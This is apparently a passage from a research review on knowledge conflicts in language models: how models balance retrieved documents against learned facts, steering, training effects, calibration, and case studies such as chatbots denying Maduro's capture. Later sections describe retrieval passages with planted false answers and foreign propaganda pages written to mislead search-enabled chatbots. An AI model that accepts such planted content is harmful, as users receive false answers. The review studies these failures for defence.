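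A decisive experiment would use documents from real searches and real users, in their natural mix of true and false, with dates and sources attached. Experts would establish the right answers independently. The claims and web passages that Hagström and colleagues collected would be a good start, since fact-checkers have already examined the claims. The researchers would ask each model every question several times without a document. They would then pair the same document with each of three requests: to report what it says, to say what is true, and to answer the bare question with no hint of which is meant. They would also vary the wording, because rephrasing a question can change a model's answer.

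Researchers would need to score each type of error separately. For requests about what the text says, they would count how often the model overrides the document. For requests about what is true, they would count how often the model rejects a true correction and how often it accepts a false claim, with a separate count for documents that give good reason for doubt, such as an old date. Replies that report both answers need their own category, because whether a model discloses a conflict is separate from which side it takes, as the title of *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) suggests. People should grade the replies, at least until researchers have checked the model judges for bias.

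To interpret the result for the bare question, we also need to know what the user meant. Researchers could take bare questions from real conversations, with permission, and ask the people who wrote them whether they wanted the document's answer or the truth. Claude's 99.1% would look like good service if most wanted the document's answer, but much more like credulity if most wanted the truth.

The results would also help developers decide what to train for. If models often misreport documents but rarely believe false ones, the case for following the document is stronger. If they mostly accept false claims that carry visible signs of error, developers should train them to use those signs. If both errors largely disappear once the request is explicit, as they did for GPT-5.5 when a single sentence clarified it, the most useful training would teach models to recognize what the user wants when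 a request is unclear.

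## Can deference be trained without making a model credulous?

Reporting what a document says is a different task from believing it, but a model might use the same internal process for both. If so, training it to report a leaflet's figure more faithfully would also make it more likely to believe a misprint. If the processes are separate, a developer can improve the model's reporting without weakening its resistance to false claims. The evidence suggests that capable models can, to some extent, report a claim without believing it, but most methods for making a model defer do nothing to encourage this.

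GPT-5.5 always gave the document's answer under one instruction and rarely did under another, so its behavior can change with the task. A developer can't infer from this what further training would do, because training changes the weights, and its side effects depend on what else those weights control.

### Memory heads and context heads

Each layer of a language model has two main kinds of component, attention heads and feed-forward networks. Attention heads move information between tokens. When the model is about to state a medicine's dose limit, a head can bring in "3 grams" from the leaflet earlier in the prompt. Feed-forward networks process each token separately, and researchers often link them to the facts a model learned in training. Heads can also carry those learned facts from the medicine's name, where they are retrieved, to the place where the model writes its answer.

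Early research on knowledge conflicts sorted attention heads into memory heads, which promote the answer the model learned in training, and context heads, which promote the answer in the document. If that division held, a developer could make a model defer by switching off its memory heads. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested the division on a Gemma model with questions about capital cities. They set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how the probability of each answer changed. If removing a head made the false answer in the prompt more likely, that head had been promoting the learned answer.

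They did this with a single false sentence and with a fluent paragraph making a false claim. The table shows the four strongest memory heads for the single sentence and how removing each one changed the probability of the prompt's false answer.

| Head removed | Single false sentence | Fluent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
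| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The last two heads supported the remembered answer when the document's answer came in a sentence, but supported the document's answer when it came in a paragraph. Li and colleagues conclude that the same heads carry information from both memory and the document, and that a head's role depends on what it receives from earlier layers. Removing more heads could also have a smaller effect. With the fluent paragraph, removing the three most helpful heads raised the probability of the remembered answer from 3% to 24%, but removing the top ten raised it only to 14%.

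Their own method runs the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of a few heads that helped in every kind of conflict, and the second run adds scaled copies of those outputs. The method did well on short factual questions, but when Lou and colleagues tried it on seven more complex tasks, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B both scored lower with it on all seven.

These results rule out a simple switch, but they leave open whether a model uses the same mechanisms to understand a document and to believe it. Whether an answer comes from memory or context is a separate question from whether the model accepts the context or only understands it. The model needs the attention head that retrieves "3 grams" from the leaflet in order to quote the leaflet, even if it doesn't believe it.

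### One direction for choosing a source

Lou and colleagues looked at a layer's activity as a whole instead of at single heads. Their steering direction is the difference between a model's average activations with and without a contradicting passage. They built it from questions that the model answered correctly in five wordings but got wrong after reading a false passage, such as one placing France's capital in Lyon, and they used the layer where the two averages differed most in direction. When the model read a new prompt, they added a multiple of the steering direction at that layer, on the prompt's last token:

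new activation = old activation + *α* × direction

A positive *α* favors memory, and a negative one the passage. Positive values often had a large effect. On the altered passages of NQ-Swap, the share of answers giving only the remembered version rose from 34% to 57% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 81% in Gemma-2-9B. A direction built from a random split of the data had almost no effect.

Across many questions, changing the steering strength *α* smoothly shifted the balance between the passage and the model's prior beliefs, but individual answers changed less smoothly. Gemma first answered that the *Titanic* sank in the North Atlantic and, with enough steering, gave the passage's false answer, Saint Petersburg. In between, it placed Saint Petersburg in the North Atlantic. On another question, Llama's intermediate answer was a useful correction, that a comic came out in 1984 and not 1999.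 A developer therefore can't rely on a middle setting to make a model report a disagreement.

The researchers then applied the direction to tasks it wasn't built for, using the strength they had chosen on NQ-Swap. The scores below are on each task's own scale, out of 100.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Qwen3-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages with planted false answers | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 |
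| Ordinary web search results | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 |
| Facts from long conversations | 8.5 → 13.2 | 9.8 → 13.1 |
| Linking a request to an earlier remark | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 |
| Questions about past chats | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 |
| Rules on format and length | 33.6 → 35.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 |
| Layered writing constraints | 14.5 → 14.9 | 15.7 → 18.3 |

The first row counts the planted false answer as correct. Before steering, a model named Emmanuel Macron as the winner of France's 2017 presidential election, and afterwards it named Marine Le Pen, as the passages did. For a user who wanted to know who won, Llama's 20-point gain would be a 20-point increase in wrong answers. On ordinary search results, where the score rewards the right answer, the four models gained only one to three points. The gains on rules were mostly small too, and Llama's were little larger than the margin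 of error. (The paper's examples for these tasks list positive values of *α*, so it seems to have reversed the sign there.)

The direction probably has more to do with how much the model uses its prompt than with what it believes. A rule such as "write four bullet points" is neither true nor false, so a model can follow it more closely without believing anything new. Lou and colleagues also built directions from passages that agreed with the model and from irrelevant ones. These had cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90 with the original, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In one set of conflicts, the original direction raised the share of remembered answers from 16% to 87%. The direction from agreeing passages raised it to 73%, even though those passages did not contradict the model.

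This doesn't show whether a developer can improve how well a model reads documents without also making it more likely to believe them. The retrieval prompts contained passages, a question and the word "Answer", so a model that answered "Marine Le Pen" could have been reporting the passages accurately or expressing a false belief about the election. A direction that strengthened only comprehension would have produced the same scores as one that also strengthened belief in the passages.

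### Keeping a claim apart from the truth

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a model keeps two versions of a fact apart. In the prompt, Anna believes a cup is blue, but the cup is really red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked about the cup. The researchers traced this to a shared slot and a separate router. The slot, in the model's activity, holds a color without labeling it as belief or reality. The router, active where the model reads the question, selects whose version to use.

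When Steele and colleagues changed the contents of the slot, answers about reality changed as much as answers about Anna's belief. If models handle leaflets the same way, amplifying the "3 grams" in the slot would make them better readers but also easier to fool. Training the router could improve reading without making them easier to fool. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt supplied both colors, whereas in a knowledge conflict the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. The ability to separate belief from reality also emerged only somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so smaller models may not have it to build on.

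*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) examines a failure of this selection. When users stated a false belief and asked the model to confirm that they held it, models often checked the claim instead and denied that the user believed it. A single instruction raised their accuracy, so they could do the task once they recognized it. Models that failed also paid more attention to the claim, and reducing that attention partly corrected the failure in at least one model.

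Reporting someone else's view may affect what a model treats as true. Researchers can estimate this with a truth probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied such probes to models playing characters with the worldview of another era. The probes' readings shifted toward the characters' beliefs, but only partway. A model summarizing a false leaflet might shift in the same way, though summarizing, unlike role-play, doesn't ask the model to adopt a view.

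### What the training text teaches

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained small models from scratch to see where a model's balance between memory and documents comes from. The training data were biographies of 50,000 invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university and field of study. Because the researchers wrote all the text, they could change one property of it at a time.

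When each training document described a person only once, the model memorized the facts but never learned to use a passage. In another version, each document described three people twice in different words, with the paragraphs shuffled. The model could then predict a second description by copying from the first, and it learned both to recall facts and to use a passage. But earlier paragraphs were never wrong in this training, and when a passage conflicted with a memorized fact, the model nearly always followed the passage, even if it recalled the fact with high confidence.

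Kim and colleagues then replaced 1% of the facts in each document's opening paragraph with false ones. Copying from the document was now right at most 99% of the time, and once the model's memory became more accurate than that, it started to favor memory. This also made the model much worse at reading documents. By the end of training, it could find the answer in a passage about a person who wasn't in its training data only 31.5% of the time, even though it had no memory of that person to conflict with the passage.

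This loss shrank when some people appeared far more often than others, as they do in real text. The table shows how often each model found the answer in a passage about an unfamiliar person.

| False facts in opening paragraphs | All people equally common | A few people very common, most rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

The model couldn't memorize the rare people well, so it still had to read about them in the passage. When the training data also contained 1% errors, the model came to prefer its memory for common people and the passage for rare ones. With uneven frequency but no errors, it followed passages too readily. Real text has repetition, noise and uneven frequency, and the researchers warn that developers who remove repetition and noise too thoroughly may damage this balance.

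The result is encouraging because the same model learned to resist false passages and kept most of its ability to read. But it learned which source to prefer for which person, not the difference between reporting a claim and believing it. Its training text included no questions about what a false passage said about a famous person, so nothing in training pushed it to learn to report such claims.

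Published models show some of the same patterns. During training, Pythia models learned to use a passage before they could reliably recall facts, then shifted from relying on the passage toward relying on memory. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models generally favored memory more. In 17 of their 31 models, a passage was clearly less likely to override the model's answers about frequently mentioned countries, but Qwen3-32B showed no such pattern.

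In the same study, irrelevant text also changed how often models followed a false statement in the prompt. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of a Pythia model's answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, the same kind of filler lowered that share by as much as 28 and 39 percentage points. A developer who trains a model to defer the right amount on short prompts may therefore find that it defers too much or too little on longer ones.

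### How instruction tuning shifts the balance

After learning to predict text, most models go through instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and good answers. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) measured deference throughout this stage and found that it rose and then fell, even though many of the training examples include a text to work from. In Llama 2 7B, reliance on a context that contradicted the model's beliefs rose from 30% to 60%, then dropped to about 35%, while scores on standard tests kept improving.

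Goyal and colleagues traced the fall in the model's reliance on context to training examples in which the text contains something the model already knows. A model has to read a table of scores to rank players by them, but it can name Lionel Messi's country without reading the account of his career it is given. Early in training, the model makes most of its errors on examples that require reading, and correcting them teaches it to use the text. After that, more of the remaining training signal comes from examples like the Messi question, where using memory also reduces the error. When they removed the quarter of examples that the model could most easily answer without the text, its reliance on context hardly fell.

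Adding passages with altered facts was less successful. It made Llama 2 follow false biographies more often, but it didn't help the model follow an instruction to end the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy." When these passages amounted to 10% of the original training set, accuracy on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test, fell from 76% to 62%. According to the researchers, this happened because the altered passages discouraged answers that agreed with the facts, and most correct answers on SQuAD agree with them.

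Other studies find different effects. Kim and colleagues found that tuning moved two models strongly toward documents. Pythia-6.9B gave the remembered answer in 87% of conflicts before tuning and 18% after, and Olmo-7B went from 55% to 21%. They compared the models only before and after tuning, so they could have missed a peak in between, and their results are compatible with the rise and fall. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the further training behind Qwen3 lowered the probability of remembered answers by 13 points on average, while the training behind Ministral-3 Instruct raised it by 21. A developer can't assume that instruction tuning will move a model toward documents or away from them.

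The most direct evidence of a drawback comes from *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026). The researchers trained five Qwen3 models on exam questions in health, law, economics and psychology, and each question came with eight short documents. Some models got documents about another subject, while others got documents about the question's subject, none of which were written to mislead. The researchers then tested the models on new questions with helpful documents, misleading documents or none.

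Training models with relevant documents made them more accurate when the test documents were helpful too. But it widened the gap between their accuracy with helpful documents and with misleading ones by 18 to 43 points, with the smallest increase in the largest model. Their accuracy without documents fell by 2 to 6 points, although in one model the drop could be due to chance. The training never rewarded the models for doubting a document.

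In three of the models, Uzunoglu and colleagues also compared training only the attention heads with training only the feed-forward networks. The models with trained heads scored 2 to 9 points higher with helpful documents and 6 to 12 points lower with misleading ones. Strengthening the heads, which carry information out of a document, thus increased the effect of both true and false documents. A single shared setting would produce this result, but so would two separate settings if the training data never rewarded using them differently.

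Passages that agreed with a model's knowledge weakened its reliance on text in one study, while helpful documents strengthened it in another. This is probably because a model learns to rely on whichever source makes it easier to get the example right, which is memory when it already knows the answer and the document when it doesn't. Uzunoglu and colleagues found support for this idea in tiny models learning artificial tasks. The models came to depend on worked examples in the prompt mainly when those examples made the task easier to learn.

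Developers can use training data to teach a model when to defer to a text. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wang and colleagues (2025) identified training examples whose answers depend on the user's text and added a marker to signal that the model should rely on that text. Such examples were rare in the three training sets they examined. The marker preserved the models' use of context without harming their general ability to follow instructions. A developer could extend the idea by pairing the same false leaflet with two requests, rewarding "3 grams" when the user asks what the leaflet says and "4 grams" when the user asks what is true.

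Variety within a single prompt also seems to matter. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that when a model trains with examples in its context, the contrast among those examples determines whether it learns from them or copies them indiscriminately.

### Comparing remedies for people and models

The main remedies differ in what they change and what they cost.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
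|---|---|---|
| Refutation text, for people | The belief a reader has in mind when the correction arrives | The writer must know the misconception |
| Marking errors, for people | Whether readers compare each claim with what they know | Effort, and no help with errors they miss |
| Instruction to a model | Which source the model tries to use | Someone must know which source the task needs |
| Context-aware decoding | How much the document affects each word | Extra computation, and a boost for false documents |
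| Training on altered passages | The model's default | Lower accuracy on some true passages |
| Steering | Activity at one layer | Access to the model's internals, and some lost right answers |

A refutation text corrects one belief without changing how much the reader trusts other texts. Decoding, steering and training on altered passages change how much a model relies on any text it reads. These methods can correct many outdated beliefs at once without anyone having to list them, but they also make the model more likely to believe a forged document.

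An instruction is the easiest remedy to apply, though it doesn't always work. In tests by Li and colleagues, one model's average accuracy was 11% when a false sentence came before the question and almost zero after a fluent false paragraph. Telling the model to answer from memory raised these figures to 30% and 11%, without changing its 78% accuracy when there was no conflict. Removing attention heads, in a version of the earlier method, raised them to 41% and 42% but lowered accuracy without conflict to 61%.

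Steering does similar harm. When Lou and colleagues steered a model toward context on questions it had answered correctly without a conflicting text, it lost 8% to 15% of the right answers, depending on the dataset. It also lost 2% to 19% when steered toward memory, which one might expect to be harmless here.

Training a model to be faithful to a text can also weaken its ability to follow instructions, which it needs to judge when to be faithful. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), researchers trained Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, on tasks that required it to use a supplied text. It became more faithful, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%. A model that misreads requests is less likely to notice whether a patient wants a summary of a leaflet or advice. Wang and colleagues avoided this loss with their marker, so it isn't inevitable.

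Developers can also adjust how much a model trusts documents by changing the amount of error in its training data. Kim and colleagues showed that a short round of further training on false passages could move a small model toward relying on its memory, while accurate passages could move it toward relying on documents. They suggest using more errors for models that search the web and fewer for those that work with curated legal or medical collections. This sets one level of trust for each application, which suits an assistant that reads only a hospital's approved leaflets better than one that handles every kind of document.

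Even a single shared setting could be enough if a developer can change it between requests. A service could steer a model toward the leaflet when a user asks for a summary and not steer it when she asks for advice. This is harder when one reply needs both a summary and advice. To write "the leaflet gives 30 grams, which looks like a dangerous misprint," the model has to report the figure without believing it.

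### A test for comprehension and acceptance

A researcher could test for separate processes by asking about the same false document in several ways. Suppose a model knows that a medicine's limit is 4 grams and reads a leaflet that wrongly gives 3. The questions could be these:

| Question | Answer if it understood the leaflet but doesn't believe it | Answer if it believes the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
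| What limit does the leaflet give? | 3 grams | 3 grams |
| Does the leaflet allow seven tablets of 500 milligrams? | No | No |
| Is 3.5 grams a day within the medicine's limit? | Yes | No |

The first two questions measure comprehension. The second is more informative, because models copy contradictory sentences well but have trouble drawing conclusions from them. The third question, which doesn't mention the leaflet, measures acceptance. *Believe It or Not* (2025) uses a similar approach to measure how deeply models believe facts that researchers have implanted in them. A judge decides whether a model's answers about the consequences of a claim fit the false account or the true one.

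The researcher would then steer or train the model and ask the questions again. Suppose comprehension rises from 80% to 95%. If acceptance of false leaflets also rises, from 40% to 70%, the method has made the model more credulous. If acceptance stays at 40%, the method has improved only reading. A second method that lowers acceptance without harming comprehension would greatly strengthen the case that the two are separate processes, since a single result could mean that one set of questions was easier to shift. The test also needs true leaflets that correct the model's mistakes, because otherwise a model that rejected every leaflet would score well.

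To find where the separation happens, the researcher could run the model twice, following the leaflet with the first question in one run and a direct question about the medicine's limit in the other. Because the leaflet comes first, the activations on its words are the same in both runs. The researcher could then copy the activations from the end of the first question into the run with the direct question. If the answer changes from 4 grams to 3, the way the model processes the request determines which source it uses, much as the router did for Anna's cup. Training on requests would then be a promising way to improve how the model reports what documents say without making it more likely to believe them.

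A truth probe could add evidence by showing whether the model represents the leaflet's claim as true while only summarizing it. The probe might react to any claim in the prompt, so the researcher should also test it on fiction. If it responds just as strongly to a novel in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo, it is probably detecting the text's claims rather than the model's beliefs.

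## Can a model tell which source is more reliable?

Suppose a patient's leaflet gives 3 grams as the limit for her medicine, but the model she asks learned that the limit is 4 grams. To judge how far to trust the leaflet, the model needs some estimate of how likely its own answer is to be wrong or outdated. It should also give more weight to evidence about the leaflet, such as who published it and when, than to its wording. Current models do some of this, but unreliably.

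### Confidence and deference

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether models are more likely to adopt a passage's answer over their own when they are unsure. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contained the answer. They then altered the answer in the passage by varying amounts, so a dose could range from a tenth of the correct figure to ten times that figure. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, answered the questions with and without the passages.

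Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer. More confident models followed the passage less often, but the difference was modest. For each rise of 10 percentage points in confidence, the model followed the passage 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o still followed the passage 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the passage was right, each model kept its own answer 4% of the time.

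Models also resisted extreme values better than moderate ones. When asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 milligrams from memory, but the correct answer was 30. It accepted passages that gave 30 or 45, but kept its answer of 20 when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300. A model that behaves this way would reject a misprint that multiplied the dose by ten but accept one that raised it by half.

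Confidence is a useful guide only if it is higher when the model is right. Across subjects, GPT-4o's confidence often failed this test.

| Subject | Average confidence | Correct with no passage |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 88% | 58% |
| Names | 85% | 45% |
| Drug doses | 82% | 58% |
| Dates | 77% | 54% |
| Sports records | 50% | 63% |
| News | 47% | 9% |

GPT-4o was about equally confident on sports records and news, although it was right about most of the records and almost none of the news. A single confidence threshold for all subjects would keep many wrong names and discard many correct records. However, token probability is a crude measure of confidence because it depends partly on how an answer splits into tokens.

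Wu and colleagues also used confidence to correct the models. For each question, they compared the token probabilities of the model's answers with and without the passage and kept the more probable answer. This favored the passage, because almost any answer copied from a text gets a high probability. They therefore ranked each answer's probability among other answers given under the same condition, with or without a passage, and compared the ranks. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It wrongly followed the passage less often (11% of all conflicts, down from 30%) but wrongly kept its own answer more often (9%, up from 2%).

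Those figures give equal weight to conflicts where the passage is right and conflicts where it is wrong. If we count only these two errors, the correction would do more harm than good once the passage was right in about three quarters of conflicts.

### Facts that change and facts that don't

A model's confidence in an answer doesn't show whether the world has changed since its training. But a model can learn which kinds of facts change, such as who holds an office, and which stay fixed, such as where someone was born. It can then judge which of its answers may be out of date.

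Augenstein's surprising result, that models give up fixed facts more easily than changing ones, comes from *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers counted a fact as changing if people had edited its entry in Wikidata, a public database, more than once. They gave three models with 7 billion parameters Wikipedia passages that contained either the recorded answer or a similar substitute. The table shows Llama 2's results.

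| Llama 2's answer | Fixed facts | Changing facts |
|---|---|---|
| The passage's answer | 85% | 66% |
| Its own earlier answer, against the passage | 6% | 9% |
| Neither | 9% | 24% |

Llama 2 followed the passage less often on changing facts, but little of the difference came from the model keeping its own answer. Most of the extra failures were answers that matched neither the passage nor the model's own answer, so the model may have had more trouble reading those passages. Without a passage, it also got only about 13% of the fixed facts and 10% of the changing ones right, so it had few correct answers to keep. And an edit to a database may fix a typing error instead of recording a change in the world. The results are better evidence that these models failed to rely more on passages for changing facts than that they actually relied on them less.

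Marjanović and colleagues also measured uncertainty directly, by sampling ten answers to each question and checking how much their meanings differed. In Llama 2, these differences in meaning had no relation to how far a passage moved the model on facts that change over time (a correlation of 0.003). The link between confidence and deference in *ClashEval* may therefore depend on how researchers measure confidence or which models they test.

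Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, separated the two kinds of fact more cleanly by choosing relations that can't change, such as place of birth, and relations that often do, such as an athlete's team. For the changing facts, they used 2,380 changes dated 2025, after the cutoffs of all but one of their models. For example, the baseball player Juan Soto joined the New York Mets. A model that learned his old team should accept a passage about the move, because players change teams, but if it learned that he was born in Santo Domingo, it should reject a passage that says he was born in Havana.

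The table gives the results for six models that reason in writing before they answer.

| Model | Followed a false passage about a fixed fact | Followed a true passage about a changed fact |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 76% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 94% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 91% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 81% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 64% |

Only the largest model accepted true updates more often than false claims about fixed facts, and by just six points. GPT-OSS-120B could answer only 57% of the fixed questions from memory, so it sometimes followed a false passage without having known the right answer. But Wallat and colleagues found that models accepted the passage about as often whether or not they knew the answer beforehand.

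To see where the reasoning failed, the researchers had another model read the written reasoning of two of these models. For false passages about fixed facts, GPT-OSS-120B identified whether the fact could change in 79% of its reasoning but used this to settle the conflict in only 3.5%. For true passages about changed facts, the figures were 91% and 63%. Qwen3-8B usually failed earlier, noticing a conflict in only 17% of the false passages about fixed facts, although the researchers had chosen the sample so that it knew half of the answers. Written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, so these figures show only roughly where the reasoning failed.

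Telling a model today's date and its training cutoff helped it with facts that had changed. GPT-OSS-120B's correct answers rose from 64% to 71%, and to 75% when the prompt also asked it to consider whether the answer changes over time. Neither addition made it better at rejecting false claims about fixed facts. So a model might correctly conclude that a medicine's maximum safe dose doesn't change from year to year, but still accept a leaflet's false limit of 30 grams.

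### The capture that ChatGPT denied

On January 3, 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning, WIRED asked the free default versions of four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. According to the account quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." It attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* adds that Perplexity also got the news wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

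WIRED attributed the errors to knowledge cutoffs. The cutoff for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* disputes this explanation. If the cutoff were the real limit, ChatGPT would have consistently given outdated answers, but researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found that it didn't. A chatbot that can search the web has to decide when to do so, and a question about an event missing from its training data is an obvious reason to search.

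Denying an event without search results is a different failure from rejecting the results. ChatGPT had no search results, only the user's claim that the raid had happened, so some doubt was reasonable. But it was wrong to deny the event when it had no information about the previous 16 months. Claude's system prompt includes a rule against confirming or denying such claims to prevent this mistake. Perplexity's error is harder to excuse because it is a search product that advertises real-time answers.

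A test two days later comes closer to a true knowledge conflict, because ChatGPT had the evidence available and still discounted it. Republic World (2026), an Indian news site, asked chatbots whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro. ChatGPT drew on news articles that reported the capture, but it described them as speculative and rejected the premise. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the event and cited several sources. One outlet's test with one question shows that a model can discount available evidence, but not how often this happens.

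Maduro had held office for more than a decade, so everything a model had learned suggested he was still in power. But a country's leader can change, and several independent news organizations were reporting that Venezuela's had. A model that weighed both facts would have accepted the reports.

### The same claim from a user and from a document

In the Venezuelan case, some chatbots had only a user's claim to go on and others had news reports. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models treat the same claim differently when it comes from a user than when it comes from a document. The researchers gave 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic. Before each question, they included a right or wrong answer attributed to the user, a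 document or both, and the two sometimes disagreed.

The researchers estimated how much a correct claim from each source multiplied the odds that the model would answer correctly. For GPT-4o mini on common-sense questions, a correct user claim multiplied the odds by 12.1 and a correct document by 18.4. The ratio of user to document is 0.66, and a ratio below 1 means the document had more influence. Ratios were below 1 in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, with an average of 0.895, so most models were influenced slightly more by documents than by users.

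The preference for documents over users grew with the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the Llama models, the average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85, where a ratio above 1 means a preference for the user. But when GPT-4o rewrote the claims to suit each question, the ratio rose to 0.97 on common sense and 0.99 on arithmetic, so natural-sounding claims had almost the same effect whether they were attributed to a user or a document. The word "document" is weak evidence of reliability, since these documents had no publisher or date, and a user may know more about her own medicine than the writer of an anonymous page.

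Most models tended to accept claims whether they were correct or false. When their own answer was wrong, they accepted a correct claim 87% of the time from a user and 90% from a document. When their own answer was right, they kept it only 41% of the time against a false claim from a user and 31% against one from a document.

Li and colleagues then trained two models on examples with every combination of right and wrong claims. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows.

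| Training | Accepted a correction when wrong | Kept a right answer against a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 18% |
| Questions without claims | 88% | 31% |
| Questions with all combinations of claims | 65% | 67% |

If a model followed right and wrong claims at the same rate, its percentages for resisting wrong claims and accepting useful corrections would add up to no more than 100. Qwen's added up to 110 before training and 132 after, so it got better at telling right claims from wrong ones. But much of its new resistance came from following claims less often in general, and its acceptance of useful corrections fell by 27 points. The training claims contained no clue to their reliability beyond the source's label, so the model could learn only to check them against its own knowledge. To learn to judge leaflets by publisher and date, it would need training examples in which those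 details predict which leaflets are right.

### Phrasing, tone and position

The wording of a claim can be evidence of its reliability. "My brother believes the limit is 3 grams" should carry less weight with a model than "According to the regulator, the limit is 3 grams," assuming the attribution is honest. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and gave them to 18 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. They kept only the facts that a model could answer correctly on its own. They asked about both the true and the false version of each fact, so that a model's tendency to answer "no" couldn't distort the result.

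Models sensibly followed appeals to authority more than most other phrasings, and were less persuaded by reports of someone else's belief or by words such as "might." But the most persuasive phrasings also included emotional appeals and sentences written as if for a small child, such as "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London." Commands to remember the claim worked well too. None of these phrasings is evidence that the claim is true. In Du's earlier work, adding "Definitely" often made a claim more persuasive, but strong expressions of certainty weren't unusually persuasive here.

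Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false claims less than smaller ones did, although the effect of wording tended to grow with size in some families. The experiment can't show whether this growth reflects a desirable sensitivity to evidence, such as a named authority, because every claim was false, including those attributed to reputable sources. Some phrasings also called for different behavior. A user who writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" is inviting the model to play along, so a model that answers "London" may have understood her correctly.

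The order of documents shouldn't matter either, unless a search engine has put the most reliable page first. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* reports that all seven models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave extra weight to whichever document came first. The researchers estimated each document's contribution to a summary by how much including it raised the summary's probability. When several documents described different people or things with the same name, the first accounted for 69% of Llama 3.1 8B's summary, compared with about a third if each had contributed equally. Whichever document came first still had an advantage after the researchers shuffled them.

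These conflicts were between documents, so they don't directly show how a model weighs a document against what it learned in training. Order effects also vary. In the older experiment by Xie and colleagues, Llama 2 7B tended to favor the second passage. Whichever position a model favors, a patient who pasted in an old leaflet and a new one could get a different answer by swapping their order.

Llama 3.1 8B usually registered that documents conflicted, since a simple classifier could detect most kinds of conflict from activity in the model's middle and later layers, but it had more trouble using that information. To try to give the documents more equal weight, the researchers shifted the model's activity toward the average of its responses to each document alone. Accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7% on conflicts between documents from different times, and from 27.5% to 35.4% on conflicts with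 planted misinformation. Even GPT-5, the best of the seven models tested on misinformation, chose the right answer only 61.5% of the time when the false evidence imitated the style of the true evidence.

Models rely on the same mixture of good and bad cues when they read real documents. In the fact-checking experiments that Augenstein summarizes, models made more use of pages from fact-checkers and pages published after the claim appeared, both reasonable things to trust. They also preferred text that closely resembled the question. How much a model used a page was only weakly related to whether the page referred to outside sources, which a careful reader might value. Models may have favored the fact-checkers' pages because of their direct, assertive style, which a forger can copy.

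### Foreign propaganda and web search

Chatbots that search the web regularly retrieve pages written to mislead them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the US radio network ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, a neutral one along the lines of "Did this happen?" and one that assumed the story was true. In July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR also collected results from four search engines and the AI summaries that three of them displayed.

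A reply counted as a debunking only if it rejected the falsehood at the start, analyzed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three quarters of the time. When NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six corrected the premise. The AI summaries debunked most of the stories overall, but fewer than the chatbots did. Google's summaries usually succeeded, Bing's usually failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

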